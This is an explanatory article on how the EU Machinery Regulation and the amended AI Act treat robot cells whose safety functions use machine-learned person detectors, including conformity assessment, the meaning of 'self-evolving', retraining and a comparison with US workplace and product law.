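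Harmonised standards make the fourth step easier. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a cell follows a listed standard, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may use another method, but then they have to show that it meets those requirements.

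Annex I of the Regulation determines who does the assessment:

| Machine or component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not in Annex I, such as an ordinary robot cell | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B, such as devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if listed standards specific to that category cover every relevant requirement and the product follows them; otherwise a notified body |
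| Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has approved for this work. It can examine a sample of the product, the manufacturer's whole quality system, or each machine individually. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), an industry representative asked whether manufacturers of Part B products could skip the notified body if the standards were late. The Commission replied that this would not be legally possible.

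### Safety functions that learn

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches":

- safety components sold separately that have such behaviour and ensure a safety function
- machines with such a system built in, although the outside assessment then covers only that system.

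A notified body would therefore examine the learned person detector in a robot cell, but not the gripper.

The criteria for Part A help explain why it includes learned safety functions. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology. Both of these conditions fit learned safety functions. In April 2025 a representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines used AI for safety. The Commission can move a category from one part to the other, so a good standard for learned detectors could eventually let manufacturers assess these detectors themselves.

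National authorities may demand a machine's source code, which the European Union defines as software in a form that people can understand, or its programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The code can help them check a programmed speed limit, but they can learn little from a neural network's code about why it missed a crouching worker, because most of the network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training.

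### Does a frozen network count?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". This matters because developers often freeze a detector before sale, meaning they train the network, fix its parameters and install the same copy in every machine.

The narrow reading excludes a frozen network from Part A because its behaviour no longer evolves. Annex III supports this reading, since it requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The term "self-evolving" would also add almost nothing to "machine learning" if it covered every trained network.

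Intertek, a testing company, argues in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* that a system with fixed parameters may still count as self-evolving if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. This broad reading would cover nearly every neural network, and Intertek has an interest in it because it sells AI compliance services. But the broad reading fits the purpose of Part A better. A frozen detector can miss a crouching worker as easily as one that is still learning, and its failure rate is just as hard to establish. Continued learning adds the problem that the detector can change after the notified body has examined it.

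No official guidance had settled the question by November 2026. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and its expert group approved the first four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines, on 5 November, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The guide won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

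### Three arms under the Regulation

The first arm follows a fixed program and has ordinary force and speed limits, like the arm in the milling cell. Annex I doesn't list robot arms, so the integrator assesses the cell. If the cell includes a light curtain, the curtain's manufacturer is responsible for meeting the Part B requirements.

In the second arm, a learned policy chooses the movements, but a conventional safety layer limits speed and force and stops the arm. Part A applies only where learning ensures a safety function, so the integrator can assess this cell too. The documentation must show that the safety layer works whatever movement the policy chooses. If the policy continues to learn in use, the risk assessment must also cover any foreseeable hazards that result. Where relevant, such a machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why. A light on the bench could show where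 the arm is heading, but explaining why is harder because the network outputs movements without reasons.

The third arm stops only if a neural network detects a person. If the network keeps learning, the detector clearly belongs in Part A, and a notified body must assess it. If the network is frozen, whether the detector belongs in Part A may depend on who supplies it.

A frozen detector sold as a separate protective device falls at least under Part B. The company selling it could do its own assessment only by following listed standards that cover every requirement, and the main technical specification for AI in safety functions was still unfinished in April 2026. So at least for now, the company will probably need a notified body under either reading of "self-evolving".

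An integrator might instead train a detector for one cell and never sell it separately. The Regulation defines a safety component as something placed on the market independently, so the Part B entry probably wouldn't apply. On the narrow reading, Part A wouldn't apply either, and the integrator could approve the detector without any outside check. Such a detector may well have been tested less than a commercial product, so a court might prefer the broad reading.

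The second and third arms can be hard to tell apart. An arm protected by SARA shield looks like the second, but it is in the same category as the third if the shield uses a neural network to track people.

### Retraining after the sale

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A software change can qualify, but only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard or protective device that cannot be added without changing the existing safety control system.

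A factory that retrains the second arm's policy for a new part will rarely meet all of these conditions, because the safety layer still enforces the same limits. The factory may need to run new force tests, but it usually doesn't have to repeat the whole legal procedure. This is a practical reason to keep learning out of the safety functions.

Retraining the third arm's detector changes the safety function itself. If a notified body has certified the detector, the certificate covers the version the body examined, so the body would presumably have to examine a retrained version as well.

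### The AI Act after its amendment

The EU's AI Act also covers robots. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or a regulated product in its own right, and if the product is of a kind that needs outside assessment. The Commission's first example of a safety component is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot to prevent injury.

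The AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, also including AI whose failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. The Commission's example is a system that times lift doors for efficiency but could hurt someone if it failed. A learned policy with no safety layer would probably count too. But an ordinary robot arm isn't listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, so the second condition isn't met and the policy isn't high-risk on this basis.

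For this test, the Commission treats Part B products as needing outside assessment even when the manufacturer can avoid it by following listed standards. A person detector that is frozen and sold separately would therefore be high-risk whichever reading of "self-evolving" is correct. The integrator's own frozen detector might fall outside both laws' special rules.

Machinery was originally due to come under the AI Act's full set of high-risk rules in August 2027, in addition to machinery law. An amending law moved it to a part of the AI Act where few of the Act's own provisions apply directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm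 Cooley.

The requirements will return through machinery law. The Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, under a new article reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. They must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

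From January 2027, a notified body will have to assess learned safety functions, but the detailed AI requirements may not apply for up to another year and a half. In the meantime, an AI system that follows standards listed under the AI Act will be presumed to conform, if such standards exist.

### Is the robot standard on the list?

On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed both parts of EN ISO 10218:2025, the European edition of the industrial robot standard, as harmonised standards under the old directive. That list expires on 20 January 2027, so the presumption of conformity lasts only four and a half months unless the standard is also listed under the new Regulation.

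According to IBF Solutions, a copyright dispute had already put the first listing in doubt. After a Court of Justice ruling in March 2024, the European standards bodies stopped offering standards for listing for several months.

The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe the first list of standards under the Regulation as a priority. Experts were reviewing about 670 existing standards, and the Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard didn't cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. The list did not appear to have been published by early December.

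If the relevant standard is not listed in time, the integrator of an ordinary arm can still assess the cell, but without the presumption of conformity. The manufacturer of a laser scanner would have a bigger problem, because Part B allows self-assessment only under listed standards. Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it.

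### The United States

American law puts most of the duty on the employer. No federal agency approves industrial robots before sale, and there is no equivalent of the CE mark. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors rely on this general duty and on rules for all machinery, such as those on guards and lockout.

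Voluntary standards fill in the details. The American robot industry's trade association publishes R15.06, a national version of ISO 10218. A company that ignores it does not automatically break the law, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it. Customers and insurers may also require it.

Product law mostly applies after something has gone wrong. An injured worker can usually claim compensation from the employer's insurance without proving fault but can't sue the employer for negligence. The worker may still sue the robot's manufacturer over a defect. Companies must report dangerous defects in consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. A company could therefore sell a household humanoid without first showing the commission a risk assessment.

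### The case for each approach

The best argument for the American approach is that many accidents depend on how people use a robot. An assessment before sale can call for a lock on the gate, but it could not have made Ajin's employees use theirs. The American approach also lets a company introduce a useful machine before standards for it exist, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to be careful.

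But Europe also regulates employers, so the question is whether a check before sale adds enough to justify its cost. The manufacturer does that check for most robots, so the European system is less strict than it may sound. Even the certified emergency stop that Figure allegedly abandoned would not have needed an outside certificate in Europe, because emergency stop devices aren't in Annex I.

The law's main benefit for ordinary robots is that someone must assess the risks and sign for the result before anyone uses the machine. A European company that uses its own robots on its premises, as Figure does, counts as their manufacturer. It must assess the risks before first use, unless the robots are specially designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories.

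Accident figures don't show which approach prevents more injuries. A contractor studying European machinery accidents for the Commission reported that national data were inconsistent and had limited detail. Industry representatives and national officials also wanted to know whether the machine was at fault in each accident, but the American records often don't show this either.

The argument for an outside check is strongest for learned safety functions. An employer can see that a fence is missing but can't see that a detector fails on people in dark coats. The American duty covers recognised hazards, and nobody may recognise this one until someone gets hurt. A notified body can ask what the training data contain and test cases the developer overlooked. But neither the notified body nor the developer can prove by testing alone that misses are rare enough, so the certificate will rest largely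 on the body's judgement of the data and the development process.
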